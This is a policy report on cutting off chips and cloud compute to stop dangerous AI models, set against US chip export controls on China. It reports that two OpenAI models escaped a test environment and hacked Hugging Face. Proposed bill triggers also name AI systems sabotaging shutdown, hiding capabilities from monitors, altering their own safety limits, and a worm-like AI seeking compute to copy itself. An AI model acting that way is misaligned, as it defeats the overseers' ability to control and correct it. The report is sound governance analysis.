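# Cutting off chips and cloud access in response to dangerous AI models, compared with US chip export controls on China

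## What compute is and how it can be cut off

Cutting off compute means taking away the computing power that an AI developer needs to build and run its models. A government or a supplier can refuse to deliver new chips, end the developer's access to rented data centres, or switch off machines that are already running. Some people see this as the right response when a model turns out to be dangerous, and others expect it to backfire. The fullest evidence for either view comes from the United States' attempt since October 2022 to keep advanced AI chips out of China, although that policy has a different purpose.

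### Chips, training and weights

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, name three technical inputs to an AI model: data, algorithms and compute. Compute is the computing power that developers use to build and run AI models, and it comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Most of these chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which engineers first designed to draw images for games. They suit AI because the work consists mainly of multiplying grids of numbers. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, explain that a GPU does many of these multiplications at once, far more efficiently than an ordinary processor. In 2017 the chip company Nvidia added a unit designed to multiply these grids. The first version multiplied two four-by-four grids and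 added a third, performing 64 multiply-and-add steps in one tick of the chip's clock.

To build a frontier model, one of the most capable models at a given time, developers link tens of thousands of chips with fast cables in one data centre. By early 2024, such a machine could draw as much power as tens of thousands of American households, according to Sastry and colleagues.

Training builds the model. It begins with a very large set of numbers, called weights, which encode nothing useful at first. The chips process huge quantities of text, images or other data, and after each portion the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve the model's next predictions. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used in notable training runs doubled about every six months and grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled only every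 two to two and a half years. Most of the growth therefore came from buying more chips, and a developer who wants to stay at the frontier needs a steady supply of new ones.

Inference means running the finished model to answer questions or take actions. Running a single copy takes far less hardware than training, perhaps a few dozen chips. But popular services run very many copies at once, and inference already used most of the world's AI compute when Sastry and colleagues wrote. They cite an estimate from Amazon's cloud business that put the share there at 90 per cent.

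Training produces a file of weights, which anyone with a copy and enough chips can run. Training does not use up the chips. The weights are not tied to the machines that computed them, so a developer could scrap those machines and still have the model, as long as somebody kept the file. The main asymmetry in this subject is that weights are harder to control than chips. A chip is a physical object that serves one user at a time, and its holder can keep everyone else from using it. A file can be copied at almost no cost, and nobody can recall the copies after it is published. Cutting off compute therefore limits the next training run and the number of copies that can run at once, but it does not delete existing copies. If a model is open-weight, meaning that anyone may download its weights, there may be copies in dozens of countries before any authority starts looking into it.

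### The firms on which supply depends

Restricting compute is feasible because so few companies provide it. Nvidia, in California, designs most of the chips that AI developers use. Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the best chips of each year and found that Nvidia's American rivals, AMD and Intel, have narrowed the gap in performance, but not by enough to threaten Nvidia's position. Nvidia could withhold both finished chips and updates to CUDA, the software that most AI programs use to run on its hardware.

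Nvidia designs its chips but does not manufacture them. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) does, and it makes the large majority of the world's most advanced AI chips. TSMC could refuse to produce a customer's design, which would also affect companies such as Google and Amazon that design their own AI chips and could cope if Nvidia refused to supply them. In a loosely similar case, TSMC stopped production for a group of shell companies after discovering that they were ordering on behalf of the Chinese firm Huawei, according to *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, an analysis from CSIS, a Washington research institute.

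TSMC in turn depends on lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of machines that use it. ASML could withhold new machines, spare parts and servicing. For years, this would not affect a developer whose data centre is already full of chips, but it would hinder any country trying to build a substitute for TSMC. CSIS considers this equipment easier to control than the chips themselves because the machines are heavy, sold in small numbers and hard to move, install and maintain, while chips are made by the million and are easy to hide in a shipment.

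Cloud companies, at the far end of the chain, buy chips in bulk and rent out access to them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Many developers own little hardware and rent it instead, often under long partnerships such as OpenAI's with Microsoft or Anthropic's with Amazon and Google. Other developers are part of the company that owns the hardware. Google DeepMind presumably runs mostly on its parent's chips, as Epoch AI notes, so it has no outside provider that could cut off its access.

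A cloud company can refuse a customer all compute, or only compute for one kind of work. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue that providers could enforce AI rules much as airlines and banks enforce rules on passengers and payments. They judge that billing records and basic technical data would probably let a provider tell a large training run from inference and measure how much compute it used. The same data would not show what the customer is training the model to do, or whether the customer has tested it for dangerous abilities.

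Computing power is also concentrated geographically. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, estimate that the United States and China control about ninety per cent of frontier computing power. Most other governments could order a cut-off only for the modest capacity on their own soil. The Netherlands and Taiwan are the exceptions, because they host companies that everyone else needs.

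### Three kinds of cut-off

Refusing new chips is the slowest measure. The developer keeps every machine it has, and its next deliveries may be far off anyway, since large orders in 2024 took months or years to arrive for companies with budgets in the billions. A refusal today removes capacity that the developer was counting on for next year. The developer then falls further behind as rivals buy better hardware. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that Nvidia's performance in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI work doubled every 1.43 years. At that rate, a developer stuck with today's best chip would, after three years, face competitors whose chips each do a little over four times as much. Refusing new chips can therefore cripple a long-term programme, but it does almost nothing about a model that has just been found to be dangerous.

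A cloud provider can technically end or throttle rental within minutes, because whoever holds a chip controls the network connection through which customers send it instructions, and can close that connection or cut the power. Throttling means capping the number of chips a customer may use, perhaps leaving enough for inference but too few for a large training run. Legal restrictions tend to take longer. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) reports that when the United States began in November 2026 to require licences for renting large amounts of compute to Chinese companies, it gave existing providers 90 days to obtain one. A cutoff may also only interrupt training. Training programs save the weights at intervals, so a customer who has stored a copy elsewhere can resume the run if another provider will accept the customer.

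The remaining option is to switch off installed machines, including those that the developer owns. People inside the building can do this in seconds, faster than any other option. For everyone else, the speed depends on whether they can compel the people inside. A government can order a data centre on its own territory to shut down, and send the police if necessary, but it has no such power abroad. It also can't rely on the manufacturer, since Nvidia has stressed that it cannot remotely deactivate chips in the field, as Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports. The company does offer optional software that estimates where a chip is. Sastry and colleagues discuss a proposal for chips that an authority could disable remotely. They also point out that most large data centres are easy to find on satellite images, though an owner might hide one underground or inside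 another industrial plant. Unlike destroying the machines, switching them off is reversible, because the chips and stored weights survive and the operator can start the machines again when the order lapses.

Unlike a compute cut-off, an order to withdraw a model forbids a developer to offer a particular model to some or all users but leaves the developer's compute in place. In June 2026, as Woodward and Rogoyski describe, the AI company Anthropic disabled its two most advanced models for everyone after the US Commerce Department demanded licences for any foreign user. The order did not concern the company's chips. A developer under such an order loses customers and revenue, but it can still train a successor and, unless the order also covers internal use, keep running the withdrawn model internally. A cut-off leaves the model lawful but removes the means of running it at scale, and it also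 stops everything else the developer was doing on the same machines, harmless or not.

### The US chip rules for China

Export controls require a government licence to send listed goods or technology to certain countries, companies or people. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. Its October 2022 rule covered advanced AI chips, computers containing them, and the equipment and American expertise China could use to make such chips itself. The rule also tightened the terms for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, the US list of foreign organisations that may receive controlled goods only under licence. Officials were to review most licence applications with a presumption of denial, meaning they would refuse unless the exporter could justify an approval.

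The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, improve autonomous weapons systems, design and test nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and monitor its citizens. The bureau's rule was meant to restrict China's access to chips for those uses. The stated concern was what the Chinese state would do with AI, not what an AI model might do by itself. CSIS, drawing on an analysis by its researcher Greg Allen, sees a broader strategy in the measures, which is to weaken Chinese AI by denying it high-end chips, and to stop China from making such chips or the machines that make them.

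The rules have changed direction several times since. Nvidia and others responded to the first thresholds with products that fell just below them, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. The 2022 thresholds applied to how fast a chip exchanges data with its neighbours. In October 2023 BIS replaced that test with one based on performance density, roughly the computing power per unit of chip area, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains. BIS also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to discourage resale.

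The diffusion rule of January 2025 went much further. It required licences worldwide, limited how many chips many countries could receive, and controlled the weights of the most advanced models. Companies were to comply from 15 May 2025, but that month the new Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*). The formal rescission came only with the November 2026 rule (summarised in Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026).

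The US government first restricted and then allowed sales of two Nvidia chips to China. AFP's *The US-China chip war in dates* (2025) covers the H20, a weaker model that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The H200 is about six times as fast as the H20, according to Tom's Hardware, and roughly 18 months behind Nvidia's best. JD Supra reports that President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in return for a 25 per cent fee to the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then replaced the presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review. Its conditions include that shipments of a product to China may not exceed half the volume sold for use in the United States, and that an independent American laboratory must test the chips before they are shipped.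 Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the change cuts the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold.

| Date | Step | Source |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS requires licences for advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, with a presumption of denial | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| October 2023 | BIS widens the rules to weaker chips and more countries | Mondaq |
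| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the diffusion rule, a worldwide licence requirement | Mondaq |
| April 2025 | Washington requires licences for Nvidia's H20 | AFP |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration announces the rescission of the diffusion rule and does not enforce it | Mondaq |
| July 2025 | Nvidia says that Washington will license H20 sales again | AFP |
| December 2025 | President Trump allows sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers; the formal rule follows in January 2026 | AFP |
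| November 2026 | BIS extends licensing to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies | Holland & Knight |

The US chip export controls on China are the natural comparison for a cut-off because they are the longest and largest attempt so far to deny compute to capable AI developers, and four years of them have shown how the developers, their suppliers and their government responded. But the controls target a whole country, which has its own chip industry, a government willing to pay for substitutes, and data centres that no American official can enter. A cut-off over a dangerous model would more likely target one company, often within reach of the government giving the order. The aims also differ. The US government wants to stay ahead and hamper the Chinese military over a period of years, so a lag of some months between American and Chinese models might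 count as a success. The same lag could be worth very little to someone trying to stop a particular model from running next week. The Chinese case is therefore most directly relevant to refusing new chips and, since November 2026, to ending cloud rental, but it provides no evidence about switching off installed machines, which the controls have not tried.

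## The case for cutting off compute

People who favour cutting off compute argue that by the time anyone finds out a model is dangerous, its weights and the ideas behind it may have spread too far to take back. But whoever controls the chips can still stop the training of the next model, without having to find every copy of the weights.

### The argument from the properties of compute

The usual form of this argument comes from Sastry and colleagues (2024), who hold that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms because it has four properties. Outsiders can detect it, since a large data centre needs a big building and a large power supply. Its owner can withhold it from a particular user. Anyone can measure it by counting chips and the operations they perform. Finally, very few firms supply it. Algorithms lack these properties, since a researcher who has read about one can use it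 anywhere and its inventor cannot take it back.

The practical side of the idea is slightly older. Banks use know-your-customer checks to establish who a client is before providing a service. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed extending this duty to companies that rent out compute, but only for customers who use a great deal of it. The provider would verify such a customer's identity, keep records and tell the US Commerce Department about anyone who fitted a high-risk profile. The government could then require the provider to refuse service.

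They wanted to define "a great deal" as a total number of arithmetic operations, because providers already bill by the chip-hour, and chip-hours can be converted into operations. If a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and a training program keeps it busy 40 per cent of the time, it performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in one of the 2026 bills in Congress, would take about 70 million chip-hours, or 30,000 chips running for a little over three months. A provider could hardly miss a customer of that size, and would notice it during the run, before there were any finished weights to copy. Supporters favour compute mainly because it lets an authority act that early.

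Egan and Heim also compared renting with selling. The United States cannot recall an exported chip or control how it is used, and a buyer can pool many small shipments into one large machine. A rented chip provides computing power only for as long as the provider allows. Egan and Heim therefore opposed a blanket ban on Chinese cloud customers. They expected American providers to lose market share under a ban while China concentrated on its own chips or found access elsewhere. The same reasoning implies that frequent cut-offs could weaken the threat of future ones. The threat is strongest against a developer who still depends on the supplier, and each cut-off gives other customers a reason to become less dependent.

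Their scheme might also help against an AI system acting on its own. In a footnote, Egan and Heim imagine a model that behaves like a computer worm and tries to acquire more compute, for instance to copy itself. Such a system would have a harder time fooling a provider that checks whether each large customer is a real legal entity.

In 2024, Heim and colleagues set out four jobs for cloud companies: securing the models and data on their machines, keeping records, verifying what customers report about themselves, and enforcing the rules by limiting or ending service. The United States adopted part of this programme in its November 2026 licence rule for cloud rental, because of its rivalry with China.

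The argument is weakest where it infers danger from compute. Models trained with more operations have tended to be more capable. But as methods improve, the same ability takes fewer operations each year, so a fixed threshold misses more of the models it was meant to cover. Egan and Heim therefore proposed revising the threshold regularly. Their scheme also covers only the development of models, so it would do little about a finished one.

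### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Two days later Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would let the government order companies to slow or shut down such systems. According to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), Lieu cited the hack and the White House's recent restrictions on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. He wanted the government to have a clear legal procedure for such cases.

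The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover an AI system if the compute used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices, the company operating it offers it to outsiders, and that company and its affiliates together earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from it in the previous calendar year. Operators that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update the definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year thereafter, so the figures could change quickly.

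An emergency order requires a "covered incident", which must happen outside structured testing. Any one of these would be enough:

- the system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and thereby kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- it conceals a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
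- its operator loses control of it, which the bill defines as the system pursuing a goal that the developer or operator did not intend.

The last item has no minimum level of harm. Its examples include a system that alters its own safety restrictions without permission, so on a literal reading a coding agent that disabled a safety setting to finish a job faster would qualify. But the trigger is narrow in its timing, because the incident must already have occurred. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the emergency clause does not let the Secretary act on a forecast. The clause might not have applied to the Hugging Face hack, which began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an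 AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

Under the proposed procedure, a company has 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. The Secretary, acting through the director of the government's cybersecurity agency, consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and decides whether a covered incident has occurred. If one has, the Secretary may order the company to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The company must comply as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where it can, and confirm that it has carried out the order. Officials check compliance through audits, operating data or visits. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request is considered refused. The company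 can also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

The bill would require companies to maintain only four abilities: to stop inference, to end user access, to suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and to shut the system down. Anadolu Agency's explainer also lists the ability to reduce a system's computing power as a requirement, but the bill places it among the graduated measures that the Secretary must consider when writing the detailed rules. Those measures also include slowing the system's output, disabling one capability, and moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary could leave reduced compute out of the rules, though an order for "proportionate" action could presumably still require it.

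Breaking the general rules could cost a company up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order up to $20 million a day. A company that only just meets the revenue test earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so the larger fine would be nearly 15 times its daily revenue. For a company with a hundred times that revenue, the same fine would be about a seventh of its daily revenue. Such a company might pay the fine and carry on, and the government would then have to ask a court to order it to comply.

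The bill relies on the developer to turn down or switch off its own model. It places no duty on chipmakers, or on cloud companies that only rent out machines. In this report's terms, it is closer to an order to withdraw a model than to a cut-off. It has no further step in which suppliers would act if the developer refused, and supporters of cut-offs would see such a step as the obvious addition.

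The bill is not law. Broadband Breakfast reported on 26 November 2026 that it was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-ranking post, wanted it passed before the current Congress ends in early January.

### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a broader bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the US House of Representatives on the same day. Most of it concerns published safety plans, incident reports and outside audits, but one section would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, internal use or release. The Secretary could therefore stop a training run. The power would apply to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

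Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk" before acting. This is a present or impending risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve weapons assistance that is not publicly available, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The Secretary could act on a forecast, whereas the Kill Switch Act requires an incident to have occurred already, even if it did no harm. The largest developers would have to hire licensed outside assessors. An assessor who found such a risk would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

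A provisional order could take effect at once but would expire after 45 days at most. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding based on the facts at that time. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

Two of the bill's provisions would affect access to compute, although the bill does not mention suppliers. An order would bind anyone who knows about it and takes part with the developer in the forbidden activity. A cloud company that knowingly kept hosting a suspended training run would therefore probably be breaking the order too, so restricting a model would have an effect something like cutting off its compute. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a developer's model work on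 grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, so the government could no longer use another law to ban chip or cloud access for that purpose.

The two bills set their thresholds at roughly the same size of training run. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the 70 million chip-hours in the earlier example would cost $140 million, not far from the $100 million threshold in the Kill Switch Act. Both thresholds would become too high over time. As compute gets cheaper, models of today's size will fall below the Kill Switch Act's threshold unless the Secretary lowers it. The FRONTIER Act lets officials raise its threshold but not lower it, even though better methods will let developers reach the same abilities with fewer operations.

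This bill has not become law either. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and thought a combined package could be ready for a floor vote in December. Broadband Breakfast reported that by late November Trahan had outlined a version that would let states keep stricter laws, but had not published its text.

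### Halting all frontier training

Under both bills the government would act against one developer at a time. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, want governments to be able to stop dangerous AI work everywhere at once. Their paper *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) sets out what a coordinated halt would require, including tracking where chips are, gathering them into registered data centres that inspectors can visit, and monitoring the factories that make new ones. They want governments to build this capacity in advance, even if it is never used. A government that does not know where the chips are cannot switch them off in a crisis, and finding them would take years.

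Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Enforcing such a ban would require checking that nobody was building such a system in secret, and large concentrations of chips are the most visible sign that someone is.

In October 2026, Fithian, Holliday and others proposed a different approach, in which manufacturers would produce only chips that cannot train new models. People could keep using existing AI, and even use more of it, but the supply of chips that can train new models would stop growing.

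Such a chip would exploit the differences between inference and training. In inference, data passes through the model in one direction and the weights stay the same. In training, the chip must also work backwards through the model to calculate how each weight should change, then write the new values. This takes extra memory for intermediate results, and it usually takes more precise arithmetic because each change is tiny. When thousands of chips train one model together, they must also constantly exchange their calculated changes over very fast links.

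A designer could remove any of these things. The most drastic design would build one model's weights permanently into the circuits, so the chip could never run anything else. A less drastic design would load only weights that an authority had approved and prevent programs from altering them. Slower links between chips would make large training runs impractical but leave small groups of chips useful for inference.

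The restriction is easier to get round on more flexible chips. Training and inference use the same basic arithmetic, so skilled engineers could probably recover some ability to train on a chip that runs arbitrary programs. Developers also use finished models to generate training material for new ones. They could do this on restricted chips and use a smaller stock of ordinary chips to update the weights. Existing ordinary chips would also stay in use for years. The proposal would therefore slow the growth of training capacity rather than end training, and it would work only if TSMC and its few competitors all took part.

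### Amodei's proposal and the supporters' interests

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, moved some way towards this position during 2026. In June he said the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of models that present unacceptable risks (Miami Herald, *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*). On 30 November he went further and called for "blocking the training or deployment" of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security (Associated Press, via WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

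He would extend control to what companies do with unreleased models. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) explains that mandatory risk assessments would cover internal training and use, and that a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones. A ban on release would not stop a company from using an unreleased model to help develop its successor.

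Amodei proposes a cut-off only for China. He wants the United States to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment and to end Chinese remote access to data centres. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei supports the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills for this purpose. Amodei proposes legal limits for American developers, but not a general halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. If the chip controls keep China behind, American companies can go more slowly without losing their lead.

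Anthropic would also profit from the Chinese half. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so anything that holds Chinese developers back protects Anthropic's sales. Anthropic had raised $81 billion on the stock market less than two weeks before the essay appeared. The domestic half is harder to explain by self-interest, because it would bind Anthropic too, and the company has postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Still, a rule that slowed every leading American developer equally would hurt Anthropic less than slowing down alone.

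Other early supporters also had interests. Egan and Heim note that Microsoft had already proposed know-your-customer checks in 2023. Microsoft rents out vast amounts of compute, and checks on large customers would cost it much less than a ban on serving them. At about the same time, Mustafa Suleyman, then running the AI start-up Inflection, suggested that the United States sell its best chips only to buyers who accept minimum safety standards. Sastry worked at OpenAI when the 2024 paper came out. By contrast, the organisations behind the Kill Switch Act are campaign groups. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’* names the AI Policy Network, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ControlAI and the Alliance for Secure AI.

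The argument may be right despite these interests, but they are a reason to check it against what has happened when governments restricted compute. It is specific enough to be checked this way.

### What the case predicts

If compute is as easy to withhold as supporters believe, a cut-off should take effect quickly. A developer who loses rented machines should lose capacity within hours or days, and one who can't buy new chips should fall noticeably behind within one or two hardware generations. A long delay before any visible effect would count against the argument, especially if the aim is to address an immediate danger.

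The lost compute should also be hard to replace. The argument depends heavily on there being few suppliers, so a developer refused by all of them should have nowhere else to go. Smuggled chips, data centres in third countries and home-made substitutes would each weaken this prediction, but only in proportion to the capacity they provide. A few thousand smuggled chips would make little difference to a developer that needs a hundred thousand. More efficient training methods would help the developer in a different way, by reducing the number of chips it has to replace.

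Finally, a cut-off should do little harm to outsiders. Since a provider can measure each customer's use and cut off one without affecting the rest, hospitals, universities and small companies should be able to carry on. Supporters seem least sure of this prediction. The Kill Switch Act directs officials to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure and whether to require a move to backup systems. These provisions would hardly be necessary if a shutdown could harm only the developer. Suppliers are outsiders too, and they lose a customer. If that customer is as large as China, they may lose a good part of their market.

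## The case that cutting off compute backfires

Most people who expect a cut-off to backfire accept that few companies supply AI chips. They argue that a customer that loses its supply, or fears losing it, has a reason to find or build another. Once it does, the original supplier has less to withhold. Most of these critics are writing about China, so their argument needs some adapting before it applies to a single developer with a dangerous model.

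### How a supplier loses its hold

The theory behind the objection comes from political science. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) describes the world economy as a set of networks in which a few hubs have far more connections than everyone else. These hubs form without government planning, because newcomers tend to connect to whoever already has the most connections and many services become more valuable as more people use them. This makes leaving hard, since a customer who leaves alone loses the benefits of sharing a network with everyone else.

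A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. Both require suitable laws and agencies as well as a hub. Together with its allies, the United States could exclude foreign banks from SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to arrange international payments. On the internet, it could collect information but had no legal means of making American companies exclude others. For AI chips, the hubs are companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, and export controls supply the legal means. The Stimson Center's *The “Chokepoint” Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* traces the idea of technological choke points to articles that Carrick Flynn and Saif Khan, then at Georgetown University, published in 2020.

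Farrell and Newman expect states that suffer such pressure, or fear it, to isolate themselves from the network or try to reshape it. A state stays only while the benefits of the hub outweigh the drawbacks. Suppose, for illustration, that doing without American chips would cost a company $1 billion a year, and that losing them suddenly would cost it $10 billion. If the company cares only about average cost, it should switch once it thinks the chance of a cut-off is above 10 per cent a year. Cutting off one customer raises that estimate for all the others, which is why critics say that using this leverage uses it up.

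Even the threat of a cutoff can start a search for alternatives. After Western governments threatened to exclude Russia from SWIFT, President Putin said that other countries were already looking for alternatives and that the Americans were "simply cutting the branch they are sitting on". Years before the 2022 controls, the US decided to exclude ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company, and Farrell and Newman think this led Beijing to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips.

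*The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner 2020) defines a hub's power as a bargaining advantage. A supplier that has already cut off a customer has little left to bargain with except an offer to resume supply. CSIS argues that export controls on China matter only as long as the United States and its allies have technology that China needs. The Internet Governance Project, a group of internet policy researchers, calls the loss of market dominance inevitable. Farrell and Newman, however, expect networks to resist change in the short to medium term, so a hub's power might last long enough for an emergency even if using it makes it end sooner.

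### A captive market and lost sales

Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, said in May 2025 that US chip export controls gave Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to develop faster, according to Arab News' *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a ‘failure’* (2025). A new chipmaker normally struggles to find buyers because its early products are worse than Nvidia's and come with less software, and without buyers it earns no money to improve them. A ban on the better product forces Chinese developers to buy the local chip, write programs for it and put up with its faults, and their payments fund the next version.

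In *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* (2026), Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, argues that uncertainty has much the same effect as a ban. In his view, no company can build a billion-dollar business on technology it may lose at the next change of administration. He notes that Chinese agencies and industry groups have often opposed returning to American suppliers even after Washington eased its restrictions, so if he is right, lifting a cut-off does not undo the damage.

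In April 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed Huang on two claims that seem to conflict: that Nvidia would win Chinese customers because its chips are better, and that China can manage without them. Huang answered that people use what they have when they can't get something better. The two claims are compatible if Chinese chips are worse today and improve because of the ban. But then the ban does hold China back for a while, and the question is whether that delay matters more than the later improvement in Chinese chips. Patel thinks it may, because models that can attack software on a large scale are arriving within these few years.

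Patel also doubts that selling chips would keep China dependent. Tesla and Apple sold their best products there for years, and Chinese makers of electric cars and phones prospered anyway. Huang replied that a driver can easily change brands, but switching to a different computing system takes a lot of time and work.

Lost sales may hurt American suppliers in two ways. CSIS points out that sales revenue pays for the chip industry's heavy spending on research, and Castro adds that customers forced away from American products help finance American companies' competitors. According to CSIS, American companies with less business in China are also reportedly less able to follow what Chinese chipmakers are doing. In Farrell and Newman's terms, the United States has lost part of its panopticon (its ability to gather information through a network) by using its chokepoint (its ability to cut others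 off from that network).

In reply, CSIS's *Back & Forth 5* accepts that controls cost American companies sales but argues that those companies' position relative to competitors matters more. On this view, the danger is that a foreign rival makes the sale instead, so the damage depends on whether other countries join the controls. The loss is also smaller when Nvidia can sell the same chips to someone else.

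### Efficient methods and rival standards

Scarcity can also push developers to do more with the chips they have. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it, so a developer that loses half its chips but triples its efficiency has one and a half times its previous effective compute. Huang told Patel that Chinese researchers come up with "extremely smart algorithms" because they are short of compute. He said basic chip technology improves by about 25 per cent a year, while better methods can bring tenfold gains. One method he praised is mixture of experts, which divides a model into parts and uses only a few for each piece of text.

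Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that used memory more efficiently and trained its models partly on synthetic (computer-generated) data. It concludes that chips are not a permanent chokepoint, but accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' compute.

If a restricted developer finds methods that need less compute, a rival with more chips can adopt them too, especially if the developer publishes them. Scarcity may therefore make the restricted developer more capable without closing the gap with its rival. But these methods would also let developers with fewer chips build a dangerous model.

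Huang also feared that Chinese open-weight models would run best on Chinese chips. Developers in the Middle East, Africa or South-East Asia who downloaded those models would then have a reason to buy the chips too, and American companies would lose their influence over how the rest of the world builds AI. Patel objected that models are not tied so closely to hardware, since Anthropic runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Amazon and Google. Huang again answered that switching takes a lot of work.

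Chatham House worries more about America's allies. Washington has changed its chip policy so often that friendly governments must be careful about relying on AI systems they do not control, and many have started their own "sovereign AI" projects. Farrell and Newman, following an earlier argument by Drezner, think the most plausible way for the United States to lose a network is for its allies to leave it. Allies are the countries best able to build an alternative, and in the chip industry they also host ASML and TSMC.

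Chatham House supports some restrictions on compute. It wants allied governments to combine compute thresholds for training with checks on cloud customers and limits on who may query a model and how much, because a developer would find it harder to evade all three at once.

### When the later costs are worth paying

The harms of a cut-off mostly come later than its benefits, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how urgent the danger is. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) applies this reasoning to China. Superintelligence means AI that far surpasses people at every cognitive task. If it is only a few years away and requires the best chips, a short delay for China could give the United States a permanent advantage, which might be worth losing the Chinese market. If it is not close, the United States would lose that market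 for little benefit by keeping strict controls.

The article appeared in February and favoured looser controls because progress from larger training runs seemed to have stalled. That premise was soon outdated. By April, Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, a model that, as Patel told Huang, had found thousands of serious security flaws across every major operating system and browser. The condition is still useful, but it now supports tighter controls more than it did in February.

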